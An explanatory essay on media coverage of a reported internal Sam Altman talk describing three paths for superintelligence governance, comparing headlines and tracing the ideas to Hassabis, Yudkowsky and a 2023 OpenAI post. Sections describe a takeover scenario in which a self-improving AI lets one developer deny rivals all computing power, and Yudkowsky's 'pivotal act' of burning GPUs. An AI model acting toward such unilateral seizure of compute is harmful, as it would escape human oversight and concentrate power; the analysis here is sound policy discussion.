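# How the world's press presented Sam Altman's October 2026 talk on three endgames for AI

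## The talk and the report that made it public

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He has run it since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article that draws on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders, describes OpenAI as the company that ushered in the AI boom.

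In the week before 19 October 2026, Altman spoke to OpenAI's employees about ways to make the race to build superintelligence safe, or to end it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, and several companies, including OpenAI, are openly trying to build it. Altman described three possible outcomes. An international agency could police AI developers, the leading laboratories could pool their research in one body, or a single company could get so far ahead that it deprived everyone else of computing power.

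The talk was internal, and the public learned of it on Monday 19 October from *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, an article in The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business. Its reporters Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati cited two people with knowledge of the meeting. Their article is the source report for the rest of the coverage. Outlets in many languages then published retellings, meaning news items that rely on that article for their account of the talk.

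Two Chinese retellings are the most detailed. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* is a compact account for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), from the business and technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), is much longer. It credits Palazzolo and Efrati and mixes their reporting with a good deal of its own commentary.

The setting of the talk is a little unclear. Palazzolo and Efrati wrote only that Altman "told employees" about the proposals "last week". Their report came out on a Monday, so this probably means the week beginning 12 October. 虎嗅网 reported that he spoke at an internal staff meeting. A third Chinese retelling, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), describes an all-hands meeting. That may well be right, but it is the only one of these accounts to include the detail.

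### The three paths

Palazzolo and Efrati opened their article by calling the paths "three proposals the industry has discussed" for developing AI safely. By that description, Altman was surveying other people's ideas, not announcing an OpenAI plan. The word "endgames" comes from the headline, and it is unclear whether Altman used it.

The first path is an international body that enforces AI safety standards, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting civilian material into weapons. Under this "agency proposal", companies would go on building AI in their own laboratories but would have to meet common standards. 龙 adds that every country where companies develop frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, would have to cooperate. The IAEA can inspect,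 report and refer a country that breaks its commitments to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot force anyone to comply by itself. An AI agency that enforced standards would therefore need more power than the IAEA has, though Altman seems not to have specified how much more. 虎嗅网 writes that the talk left open whether the agency could delay a release, whether its inspectors could enter a laboratory and examine an unreleased model, and whether companies would have to submit to independent audits.

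Altman called the second path the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested something of the kind about ten years ago. It is modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. They fund it jointly and share machines that few of them could afford alone. In Altman's version, the main AI companies would either effectively merge or do their research through one common body, which would then supply new models to the countries taking part. A merger would end them as separate firms, while a shared research body might let them survive as businesses selling products built on the same models, though none of the fuller retellings explores this difference. Either way, the race would stop for lack of competitors. 新智元 says the plan's attraction is that no laboratory would have to fear being overtaken by a rival the moment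 it slows down. The drawback, according to the same article, is that one institution would decide when to release the strongest models, which countries receive them and when to call a halt.

The third path begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the systems and methods used to build the next AI, which then does the same. The first company to achieve this could extend its lead with every round. In Altman's scenario, it would use the resulting economic power to take computing resources away from all other developers, or, in the phrase from The Information's headline, to melt "everyone else's GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which companies train and run most advanced AI, so a developer that cannot get them cannot compete. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has warned for years that advanced AI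 could end human life, and who once used the burning of GPUs as a thought experiment.

The melting appears to be a figure of speech. 虎嗅网 describes a company strong enough to stop competitors from obtaining the chips they need. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), a retelling in an English-language Pakistani newspaper, describes the winner depriving its rivals of hardware. Neither explains how money would accomplish this. Buying up the world's supply of chips would fit the description, as would underselling every rival until none could pay for computing power.

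### What Altman said about them

Altman reportedly favours the agency proposal. According to 新智元, the two people with knowledge of the meeting said that he *appeared* to prefer it, so the preference is their impression. 龙 writes in the body of the Wallstreetcn article that he leans towards it, but the summary at the top of the same page says he explicitly supports it. The cautious version is probably closer to what the two people told the reporters, since people retelling a story are more likely to drop an "appeared to" than to add one. None of the fuller retellings quotes Altman arguing for the agency in his own words. The preference is still believable, because he put his name to a public call for such a body in 2023.

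His view of the Demis plan is harder to make out. The News International reports that he saw it as "a potential high-coordination alternative" to an arms race. The Chinese retellings have nothing equivalent, and the phrase does not sound much like someone talking to his staff. 龙 and 虎嗅网 both relay the practical difficulty that the agency and the pooled laboratory would each require large-scale coordination between companies or governments. Altman told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors in the meantime.

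Altman clearly rejected the Eliezer plan. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, in the English wording that The News International printed. He explained that he had included it only for completeness. According to 新智元, he objected that the plan would concentrate advanced AI in the hands of one company, a future he did not want. This is the only one of his three verdicts that the retellings quote directly.

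Altman also told employees that OpenAI would have to decide within about a year which path to promote. OpenAI cannot create an international agency or merge with unwilling companies, so the decision concerns what it will argue and lobby for. With the third path ruled out, that presumably leaves the agency, the pooled laboratory or some mixture of them. 虎嗅网 regards the deadline as the real news in the talk, since Altman had called for something like an IAEA three years earlier and had now set the idea beside two others and given his company a year to choose. However, the body of the article says OpenAI *must* settle the matter within a year, while the summary says Altman *hopes* to.

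On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing development alongside other leading laboratories, and many readers learned of this through digests such as Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). By October he was complaining that the industry had come up with too few workable ideas for a "speed limit" on AI. 新智元 reports that he introduced the three paths with this complaint, whereas 虎嗅网 reports that he had made it to staff on an earlier occasion. The order matters a little, because if the complaint came first in the same talk, employees heard the three paths as candidate speed limits. If he had made it weeks before, the paths may have come across more as separate answers to the question of who should control superintelligence.

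### One article behind the coverage

Neither OpenAI nor anyone who attended has published a transcript or recording of the talk, so the record consists of what two unnamed people told two reporters, as the reporters wrote it up. "With knowledge of the meeting" is a standard newsroom phrase that can describe someone who was in the room or someone who read a colleague's notes afterwards. Some details have less support, such as the claim that people inside OpenAI heard a dig at a rival in the name "Eliezer plan", which 新智元 attributes to a single person. 虎嗅网 also reminded its readers that Altman's remarks were not an official strategy document.

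The article is also behind a paywall. The summary that accompanies its link presents the three paths as industry proposals, calls Altman's account "a stark framing", and notes that the Trump administration was then setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. It cuts off just as it begins to describe the first path. Readers without a subscription therefore saw the melted GPUs, which are in the headline, but not Altman's opinion that melting them would be terrible. Someone who came across the link on social media could easily have mistaken the third path for Altman's own plan.

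Most outlets that covered the talk worked only from the text of this article or other people's summaries of it. When 龙, 新智元 and The News International all report that the pooled laboratory would supply models to participating countries, their agreement is good evidence that Palazzolo and Efrati wrote this, but the evidence that Altman said it still comes only from those two. *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, a follow-up newsletter from The Information, again says that Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. This shows that the newsroom stood by its description, but doesn't independently confirm it.

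Disagreements between retellings show where a writer has added, dropped or misread something. 龙 calls Hassabis the former head of DeepMind, while 虎嗅网 and The News International say he still runs it. The slip is trivial, but it occurs in one of the most careful retellings, and a reader without a subscription to The Information would have had trouble tracing it. Translation introduces smaller changes. In translating Altman's "Obviously I think that one's terrible" into Chinese, 新智元 keeps the "I think", while 龙 drops it and states flatly that the plan is obviously terrible. When a detail appears in only one retelling, as the all-hands meeting does, there is often no way to tell whether the writer found it in the source report or added it.

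The retelling also lasted longer than a one-day story usually does. The Chinese and Pakistani articles appeared within about two days of the source report. Handley's *Sam Altman reveló los tres posibles finales de la carrera* (2026) presented the three outcomes in Gizmodo's Spanish edition on 24 October. The Colombian magazine Semana followed with *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, describió los 3 posibles finales* (2026) on 27 October, about two weeks after the talk.

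Writers can produce very different stories from the same source, which communication researchers study as framing. To frame a story is to choose some parts of it and make them prominent. The political communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that writers can use a frame to define a problem, identify its causes, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A news item may do only some of these.

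Altman's talk, as reported, could be framed in several ways, even by writers who used the same paragraphs of the source report and got every fact right. A writer who leads with the agency proposal will tend to define the problem as a lack of common rules, caused by competition between companies and remedied by inspection. A writer who leads with the melted GPUs defines the problem as the power of a single company, and can leave out a remedy entirely.

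## Headlines about safer AI and headlines about one dominant company

The Information presented the talk differently in its headline and its summary. The headline begins "Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI" and goes on to mention a single firm that "Melts Everyone Else's GPUs". The summary describes the three endgames as proposals that people in the industry have discussed for making AI development safe. Another outlet could lead with either version and still represent its source accurately.

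Altman is the only person named in the headline, which singles out the Eliezer plan, the one he called terrible. The summary gives all three plans the same purpose and doesn't single out any of them.

It isn't clear why the headline is so vivid when the sentence is so mild. An editor may have written the headline after the reporters filed, as happens at many publications. The newsroom's follow-up newsletter went back to "proposals", which suggests that this was its considered description and that it chose "endgames" to attract readers.

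### The headlines compared

The table shows the source report's headline alongside those of five retellings. For 虎嗅网 and Semana, it also includes their separate share titles, the text shown when someone posts a link on social media or in a chat. The translations are literal.

| Outlet and date | Language | Headline | Noun for the three | Path in the headline | Where Altman's opinion first appears |
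|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 19 October | English | "Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI", including one where a firm "Melts Everyone Else's GPUs" | endgames | Eliezer plan | Behind the paywall |
| The News International, 20 October | English | "Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals" | endgames | Eliezer plan | After the description of all three paths |
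| 龙, for Wallstreetcn, about 20 October | Chinese | Altman puts forward three "endgame roads" for AI development: from international regulation to "one firm ruling alone" | endgame roads | Agency proposal and Eliezer plan | Summary under the headline |
| 新智元, on Sina, 21 October | Chinese | Altman reveals superintelligence's three great endgames! Only one maker of the strongest AI left, or else melt the whole world's GPUs | endgames | Demis plan and Eliezer plan | Well into the article |
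| 虎嗅网, 21 October | Chinese | Altman's internal speech exposed: who has the right to decide superintelligence's future? | none | none | Summary at the top of the page |
| 虎嗅网, share title | Chinese | Sam Altman internally discusses three paths for superintelligence governance, and says OpenAI cannot voluntarily lose its competitive advantage | paths | none | As above |
| Semana, 27 October | Spanish | Sam Altman, creator of ChatGPT, described 3 possible endings of the race for artificial intelligence: "It's terrible" | endings | none | In the headline, but misplaced |
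| Semana, share title | Spanish | Sam Altman, creator of ChatGPT, described the 3 possible endings of the race for artificial intelligence | endings | none | Opening paragraph |

News searches in Portuguese, Hindi, Romanian and French, no more than two in each language, found no retellings. The five in the table were easy to find, so they show how some writers handled the story but not how much of the world's coverage took either angle. A 虎嗅网 journalist remarked in an aside that the line about melting GPUs had quickly become the most eye-catching part of foreign reports and that Chinese media were quoting it widely too, though neither of the article's own titles mentions GPUs. That was one journalist's impression two days after the story broke, with no count to support it.

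None of the eight titles contains a word for safety, though any of these outlets could have based a headline about three ways to develop AI safely on The Information's own summary. The closest is 虎嗅网's share title, which includes the phrase "three paths for superintelligence governance".

All eight headlines also omit Altman's preference for the agency proposal. Only 龙's headline mentions the agency, as "international regulation", at one end of a range with one firm ruling alone at the other. It is probably the fairest of the eight because it shows how far apart the options are. The quotation marks around "one firm ruling alone" could suggest that Altman said it, but they may only mark a catchphrase, as they often do in Chinese. The phrase does not occur again in the article.

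The Demis plan gets the least attention. The Information's topic labels for its article include the IAEA and Yudkowsky, but not Hassabis, Google or CERN. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at least as startling as a new inspectorate, but only 新智元 treated it that way. Its article opens with "What! Did I hear that right?" at the idea of these sworn enemies becoming one company.

新智元's headline describes the merger as "only one maker of the strongest AI left", a phrase that on its own could equally describe a monopoly. The ambiguity fits the article's argument that merging the laboratories and melting the GPUs would lead to much the same outcome, in which only one institution can build the strongest AI. The difference would be whether the companies got there by signing an agreement or by being defeated.

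The words "or else" in the same headline make a bigger change, turning the list into an ultimatum that either the laboratories merge or somebody melts the GPUs. The headline still mentions three endgames but leaves out the agency proposal. 新智元 justifies the ultimatum in the article by arguing that if none of the giants will merge, the race will continue until it reaches the Eliezer plan. No other retelling has Altman connecting the two plans this way, so the reasoning is probably 新智元's own. "The whole world's GPUs" is a mistake. In Altman's image the winner melts everyone *else's*, and a company that melted every GPU would have none left to run its own AI. The article gives the correct version further down.

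The verbs differ too. Altman "describes" endgames in one English headline and "outlines" them in the other, and both verbs leave open whose ideas they are. 龙 chose *tichu* (提出), a Chinese verb commonly used for making a proposal. In the summary underneath, 龙 wrote that Altman was laying his cards on the table for his employees, which it called rare. That phrase implies the ideas are his own. 新智元 and 虎嗅网 both used verbs built on the character for exposing something hidden (曝), which make a staff talk sound like the disclosure of a secret plan. No headline, including the one at The Information, mentioned that the industry had already discussed all three ideas. That context would have made the talk sound more ordinary.

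### Endings, paths and proposals

In chess, the endgame is the last phase, when few pieces remain. In everyday English it can also mean a person's ultimate aim, as in "what's his endgame?", so a headline about Altman's three endgames might refer to three outcomes he foresees or three things he wants. The Chinese writers had a close equivalent in *zhongju* (终局), which means the end of a board game and, by extension, any final outcome. The Spanish *finales* means "endings", as of a film.

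Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI had about a year to decide which of the three endgames to promote. That decision is a natural next step for readers who have learned about three "paths", which people can choose or refuse, but readers who have learned about three "endings" may wonder what there is to decide, because an ending happens to people. 龙's "endgame roads" combines the two ideas, since someone can choose the road but each road leads to a fixed place.

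None of the nouns, including "path", suits all three options. "Endgames" misdescribes the agency proposal, because companies would go on building and selling AI under common rules, possibly for decades. Semana's addition of "of the race" is even less accurate, since the companies would still be racing. "Proposals" makes the Eliezer plan, which involves melting other people's chips, sound like a policy somebody recommended. Altman rejected it, and 虎嗅网 and 新智元 both point out that Yudkowsky wrote that he did not actually advocate burning GPUs. Only the Demis plan fits every description, since Hassabis did suggest something like it and it would end the competition.

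"Scenario" avoids both problems, and two of the outlets used it. The News International wrote "three governance (endgames) scenarios" in its second paragraph, which looks like a compromise between two drafts. Semana wrote under its headline that the *escenarios* "could change the course of this technology". The word is neutral, but it is a forecasting term. An international agency will exist only if governments create one, and Semana's line gives no role to governments or anyone else.

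The choice of noun is easy to overinterpret, since most of the writers switched nouns freely, probably to avoid repeating themselves. 龙 used "endgame roads", "endgame paths", "futures", "paths" and "plans" in one short article. Semana began with "endings", moved on to "scenarios", and called the agency proposal a *camino*, or path, in the sentence about Altman's preference. The noun in the headline matters more than the others only because many people read just the headline.

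### "One company dominating all rivals"

The News International published its retelling within a day of the source report, under a headline that looks like a paraphrase of the original. The headline keeps the same order and the words "endgames" and "including", the second of which lets a writer mention three things and then discuss only one. The reporter, Aqsa Qaddus Tahir, or an editor replaced the melted GPUs with "one company dominating all rivals" and moved the GPUs to the line below. The emphasis on monopoly therefore came largely from The Information.

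The substitution helps newcomers, who may not know what a GPU is but can picture a company dominating its rivals. It also makes the Eliezer plan seem less extreme than it is. Google has dominated web search for two decades and its rivals are still in business, whereas the winner in Altman's scenario would leave other developers with no computing power.

Entman's four functions were to define a problem, identify its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. The headline clearly performs only the first, by presenting the possible dominance of one company as the problem. It does not explain how that could happen or suggest what anyone might do about it. It at most implies a moral judgement, since few readers will like the idea of such a company. Someone who reads only the headline learns of a danger, but not that Altman rejects that endgame or that he prefers another of the three.

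The cause Tahir gave in the article is a developer that builds self-improving AI, gains overwhelming economic power and uses that power to deny its rivals hardware. She called this path "more frightening" herself, then quoted Altman calling it terrible. As a remedy, she reported that Altman sees global regulatory oversight as "the most balanced approach to safety", and she herself added that global coordination is becoming necessary. The article comes close to the safer-AI story, although its headline is about monopoly.

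A hurried reader of Tahir's article could easily miss Altman's preference for the agency. The headline, the line below it, the photo caption and the opening sentence all raise the prospect of one company dominating the others before the article mentions the agency. Tahir then describes the three paths in order, ending with the Eliezer plan, in which a company melts everyone else's GPUs. She turns to Altman's opinion with the words "Altman reportedly favors this path". The rest of the sentence makes clear that she means the agency, but for half a sentence Altman seems to favour the Eliezer plan. Her next paragraph, with the "terrible" quotation, removes the doubt.

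### "Es terrible"

Semana was the only outlet to put Altman's own judgement in a headline, but it misapplied it. Altman said "Obviously I think that one's terrible" about the Eliezer plan alone. Semana's headline refers to three possible endings of the race for artificial intelligence, followed by a colon and "Es terrible" ("It's terrible").

The translation causes part of the trouble. In English, "that one" makes clear that Altman means a single item on a list. Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject of a verb when it is obvious, so "es terrible" can mean that almost anything is terrible, and a reader has to find the subject in the words before it. The subject can't be the three endings, which would need the plural *son terribles*. The singular candidates are the race and artificial intelligence itself. A careful Spanish reader may well conclude that Altman called the race terrible,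 which would be stranger than calling all three endings terrible, since his company is one of the leading competitors in the race. "Creator of ChatGPT" adds to the effect by suggesting an inventor appalled at what he has started.

In Entman's terms, this headline gives a moral judgement before the reader can tell what the problem is. It names no cause and leaves no room for a remedy, because there is nothing to recommend if everything it describes is terrible. The word "including" in The News International's headline at least allows that the other two endgames could be better.

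Semana's opening paragraph corrects most of this. It says Altman pointed to *one* scenario he considers undesirable, in which the competition to develop ever more advanced systems leads to a single company gathering enough power to leave all its rivals behind. The headline keeps Altman's strong word but omits what he applied it to, which the article supplies while using a weaker word, *indeseable*. Soon afterwards, under a subheading about an international body to watch over AI, Semana reported that Altman *habría favorecido* this remedy during the talk. Spanish-language journalists use this form of the verb for claims they have not confirmed, so it preserved the caution of "appeared to prefer" better than 龙's summary on Wallstreetcn did.

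The headline may owe more to habit than to any wish to mislead. Other stories that Semana linked to from the same page have similar headlines, which combine a famous man, a very large subject and a few words in quotation marks. In one, Elon Musk describes how humanity will change within five years, and a quotation about gigantic changes follows the colon. In another, Bill Gates anticipates a "radical" transformation. Apart from the melted GPUs, "terrible" was the strongest thing Altman had reportedly said.

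The article's share title omits the misplaced quotation, so people who saw the link on social media or in a chat got an accurate if gloomy description. Those who opened the page saw "Es terrible" with the correction a few lines below. People browsing the rest of Semana's site were the most likely to be misled, because links there appear to carry the full headline, including the quotation.

Semana's share title is closer to a Gizmodo headline than to the source report. On 24 October, three days before Semana published, Gizmodo's Spanish edition ran a headline in which Altman revealed "los tres posibles finales de la carrera" (the three possible endings of the race). Semana's share title uses the same phrase, with a numeral in place of *tres*. The wording is plain enough that two writers could have chosen it independently, and Semana credits only The Information, but its writer quite possibly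 worked partly from Gizmodo. If so, the "endgames for AI" had already become endings of a race before they reached Colombia. Both Spanish titles also use the definite article, which implies that there are no other possible endings. Neither the headline nor the summary at The Information implies this.

### The safety version below the headlines

The retellings do mention safe development, but below the headline. In the second paragraph of the Wallstreetcn article, 龙 nearly translated The Information's summary, writing that Altman described three paths the industry was discussing for the safe development of AI. That paragraph also includes the reference to the Trump administration's new system of regulation. The next paragraph says Altman hopes that humans will stay in control of the technology and that power in the industry will not become too concentrated. 龙 thus based the headline on The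 Information's headline and the text on its summary. Readers could find both versions within half a minute, along with Altman's views on the agency and the Eliezer plan, which appear in the few lines directly under the headline.

新智元 mentions the agency proposal, and Altman's apparent preference for it, much later in its article. It first covers the merger and the melted GPUs, which it calls the two most radical of the three endgames, and then the history between OpenAI and Anthropic.

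A headline about safety would have had its own faults. If an outlet had announced that Altman told his staff about three ways to develop AI safely, The Information's summary would have supported every word, but readers would have pictured three sensible plans. They would not have learned that Altman considered one of them terrible, or that competition makes the problem hard. Such a headline includes the remedies on Entman's list but omits the cause. OpenAI would presumably have liked this version best. Readers at least learn from the headlines about a dominant company that something alarming is on the list, even if those headlines tie it to Altman more closely than he deserves.

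虎嗅网 came nearest to avoiding both faults. Its page headline is a question about who has the right to decide superintelligence's future. This defines the problem as one of authority, and it applies equally well to an agency, a merged laboratory and a monopolist. The share title adds the cause by following the three governance paths with Altman's statement that OpenAI cannot voluntarily give up its competitive advantage. 虎嗅网 treats this tension as the most noteworthy thing in the talk. AI companies have begun to discuss a speed limit seriously, it says, but none of them wants to be the first to brake. The share title is long and has no memorable image, but it is the only one of the eight that mentions OpenAI's own position in the race.

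## How the three proposals changed in retelling

Altman didn't invent any of the three paths. He had signed a version of the agency proposal in 2023, Hassabis has talked about a CERN for AI for years, and Yudkowsky published his example of burning GPUs in 2022. Each idea passed through Altman, two unnamed sources, The Information and the writer of a retelling before it reached readers in Pakistan or Colombia. A change that appears in several retellings probably happened early, in the talk or in The Information's report, while a change that appears in only one more likely came from its writer.

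### The agency proposal

Altman's fullest description of the agency is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), a short post he wrote with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed a system and set the level of security around it. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable.

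They also said companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow, before any international body existed. The agency would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit.

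The October version, as reported, is much less detailed, and Altman seems to have said little about how the agency would enforce its standards. 龙 and 新智元 both filled the gap from the 2023 post, listing the same powers in the same order: inspecting systems, requiring audits, and tracking computing power and energy. The post lists more powers than these, and two writers choosing from it separately would probably have made different selections, so they most likely took theirs from the source report. The selection omits the strongest power, restricting deployment, which could keep a company's product off the market when an audit might only embarrass the company. Both articles therefore describe a weaker agency than the one Altman had endorsed.

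Other writers made the agency stronger. The News International said it would enforce "strict safety protocols", conduct "pre-release audits" and independently verify compliance at every frontier laboratory in the world. Semana said the proposal would allow pre-launch reviews of what systems can do and controls on the resources that developers use. Both articles attribute these details to Altman.

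Some of these details can be traced to the 2023 post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. It mentions audits, and Semana's controls on resources look like a firmer version of its proposal to track computing power and energy. The post did not specify checks before release, although an agency could hardly restrict the deployment of a system it had not yet examined. If 虎嗅网 is right that the talk left audits and the inspection of unreleased models undecided, The News International answered two questions that Altman had not. Semana and The News International may have drawn on a passage that 虎嗅网 overlooked. It seems more likely that their writers filled in what they assumed an AI regulator would do, because testing before release has been a standard proposal in AI policy since at least 2023.

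The addition also makes the IAEA comparison less apt. National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a reactor may start up, and the IAEA's safety standards are advisory for its member states. A body that examined every model before release would work more like a medicines regulator.

Handley, in Gizmodo's Spanish edition, had the agency intervene even earlier. In his version, governments would jointly set limits to stop laboratories from developing certain capabilities without supervision. These limits would affect a company while it was still training a model. They are quite close to the capability threshold in the 2023 post, so Handley's agency may be nearer to what Altman originally had in mind, even though his wording differs most from the other retellings.

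In the post, Altman and his co-authors also suggested an alternative to a joint government project: a collective agreement, backed by the agency, to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. This amounts to a speed limit. When Altman complained in 2026 that there were too few workable ideas for one, he may have meant that nobody had worked out how to measure or enforce it, which is also true of his own suggestion. 龙 and 新智元 leave out the annual limit when they describe the post, so their readers had no reason to connect it with his complaint.

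### The Demis plan

The retellings date Hassabis's idea to about ten years ago, around 2016. OpenAI was then a new non-profit laboratory, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Hassabis can't have proposed at the time a merger of the companies now racing each other.

His better-known remarks on the subject are more recent. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see an equivalent of CERN for research on AI safety, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. In early 2025 he argued for a CERN for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He wanted an international research collaboration, again with an inspectorate beside it, and a wider body through which many countries could influence how the technology was used. In January 2026 he said he still sometimes talked about setting up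 an international equivalent of CERN. He did not suggest in any of these remarks that companies merge.

The example of CERN does not imply a merger either. Universities and institutes elsewhere employ most of the physicists who use its accelerators, and European countries kept their own physics laboratories after founding it. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, whereas in Altman's version the common institution would supply new models to cooperating countries. So Hassabis meant a shared research body. The merger and the restricted supply of models came later, probably from Altman or the source report, since 龙, 新智元 and The News International all include both.

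All three articles also keep an alternative in which the companies survive, but they describe it differently. In 新智元's version, the companies would do their research and development through the common body. In The News International's, they would channel "operational research" through an international consortium. 龙 wrote that they would *tongyi shuchu chengguo* (统一输出成果), or "output their results jointly". This is a weaker arrangement, because the companies could keep their research separate and keep racing until they had something finished to hand over. The other two versions agree with each other and better fit a plan to stop a race, so 龙 probably misread or over-compressed an English phrase.

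Writers tended to leave out the alternative when they had to be brief. The summary above 龙's article mentions only a merger of the big laboratories, and 新智元's excited opening describes them all becoming one company. Handley's article omits the alternative altogether. He wrote that the large AI companies would end up merging into a single organisation, and his account of this path doesn't mention CERN, Hassabis or any role for governments. Without those elements, the plan sounds like ordinary corporate consolidation of the kind that competition authorities exist to prevent, and a reader could reasonably wonder why anyone had proposed it as a safety measure.

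新智元 was the most careful about who had proposed what. It said Altman's version goes much further than Hassabis's, because CERN's members jointly built a collider, while Altman was talking about rival companies combining the research itself. It added that Hassabis had recently been promoting a far more modest idea, an industry body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. 龙's sentence, by contrast, presents the merger as part of what Hassabis proposed a decade ago.

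新智元 also found an earlier source for the merger in the 2023 post, where Altman and his co-authors suggested that major governments could "set up a project that many current efforts become part of". This is closer to the Demis plan than anything Hassabis is on record as saying. 新智元 went back further, to OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. Under that approach, one laboratory would end the race by standing down to help another, and nobody would need to found a new institution.

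The label also misleads by setting Hassabis apart from the agency proposal, so that someone who knew him only from the talk would think he wanted a merger instead. He had paired his CERN with an inspectorate in both 2023 and 2025, and his other recent remarks are mostly about agreement between countries. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports his view that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that the world seems to find this very difficult. He pointed to climate policy as a discouraging example. In January 2026 he said that a pause in development would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. The agency is supposed to enforce standards of this kind. In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in April, he asked for more international cooperation and coordination on safety, and said his own company was only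 one of several leading developers, which also included Chinese laboratories.

Hassabis still runs DeepMind, so 龙 was wrong to call him its former head. He co-founded the company in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with another of its research teams and put him in charge of the combined group. The source report may have described him as the head of DeepMind at the time of his proposal, which a hurried translator could easily turn into "former head".

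### The Eliezer plan

Yudkowsky gave the GPU example in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. The example depends on his expectation that the ability to build dangerous AI would spread, so that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the leading developers held back, he argued, they would only delay this, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. A leader who built only a weak, safe system would not help much either, because somebody else would later build a strong one.

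He concluded that whoever first had AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a very large task that would prevent others from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was "burn all GPUs". He pictured nanomachines (robots on the scale of molecules) hunting down the chips wherever they were.

He immediately added that he didn't think anyone should actually do this with a powerful AGI, because making nanomachines safe in such a complicated environment would be needlessly difficult. He had picked this example because every pivotal act he knew of was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss in public. If the idea of burning GPUs outraged someone, he could truthfully reply that he didn't advocate it and that it was only a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

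So he meant the scale seriously, though not the burning itself. He conceded that if nothing weaker would work, burning every GPU would be the right answer and he could no longer disown it. He used the example mainly to test other people's ideas, by asking whether a proposed safety technique could control a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many clever-sounding techniques failed this test. 新智元 explained that the example was an estimate of how much power it would take to stop everyone else.

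Calling any of this a plan overstates it. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to carry out a pivotal act safely, because any AI strong enough to do it would also be strong enough to kill people if its makers made a mistake. Near the end of the same list, he complained that humanity had no plan.

Altman kept the outline of the idea, in which the first developer to reach a certain point uses its lead to stop all the others, but changed the means from nanomachines to economic power. The purpose seems to have changed too. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent an AI from killing everyone, while in the retellings the winner cuts off its competitors simply because it can. Altman may have explained that a company without rivals would be free to be careful, which would justify including the path among proposals for safe development, but none of the fuller retellings includes this explanation.

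Yudkowsky's own recommendations have since moved a long way from a developer acting alone. In a 2023 article for TIME, he called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, argued for an international treaty to stop anyone, including the leading company, from building superintelligence. It suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

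The label was probably fair for the people in the room, because many OpenAI employees would have recognised the GPU example and known that Yudkowsky wants their company to stop. For everyone else it is misleading, because it attaches his name to a future in which one company builds superintelligence and keeps it, which he has spent years trying to prevent. 龙 and The News International both introduce him as an AI safety theorist and then immediately describe the company with all the computing power, so their readers could conclude that a safety expert had recommended a monopoly. Handley avoided the problem by leaving Yudkowsky's name out of his account of this path.

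Yudkowsky's current proposal has more in common with the agency proposal. Like Hassabis, he wants international monitoring of the most advanced work, but he would ban work that Altman's agency would regulate. Altman reportedly named the other two paths after people, but not the agency.

### What happened to the GPUs

People who discuss Yudkowsky's ideas online often write "melting" instead of "burning". Some object that melting the existing chips would achieve little unless something also kept factories from making new ones. Altman's version avoids this problem, since a company rich enough to control the supply of chips could also deny its rivals next year's chips. He had also spoken of melting GPUs before, in a harmless sense. In March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator attracted more users than OpenAI could easily serve, he posted that the company's GPUs were melting.

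The table follows the phrase from Yudkowsky's example through four retellings of the talk.

| Text | What gives the winner its power | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 | A powerful AGI directing nanomachines | The nanomachines find and burn all GPUs |
| 龙, about 20 October 2026 | Economic power from being first to reach recursive self-improvement | Other developers lose their computing resources, which "melts" all competitors' GPUs |
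| The News International, 20 October | "Overwhelming economic power" from AI that can improve itself | The winner melts everyone else's GPUs and starves rivals of hardware |
| 新智元, 21 October | Money earned from AI that can improve itself | The winner melts the whole world's GPUs (headline), or cuts off all other developers' computing power (article) |
| Handley, 24 October | Technology that no rival can match | The winner could make all its rivals' GPUs melt |

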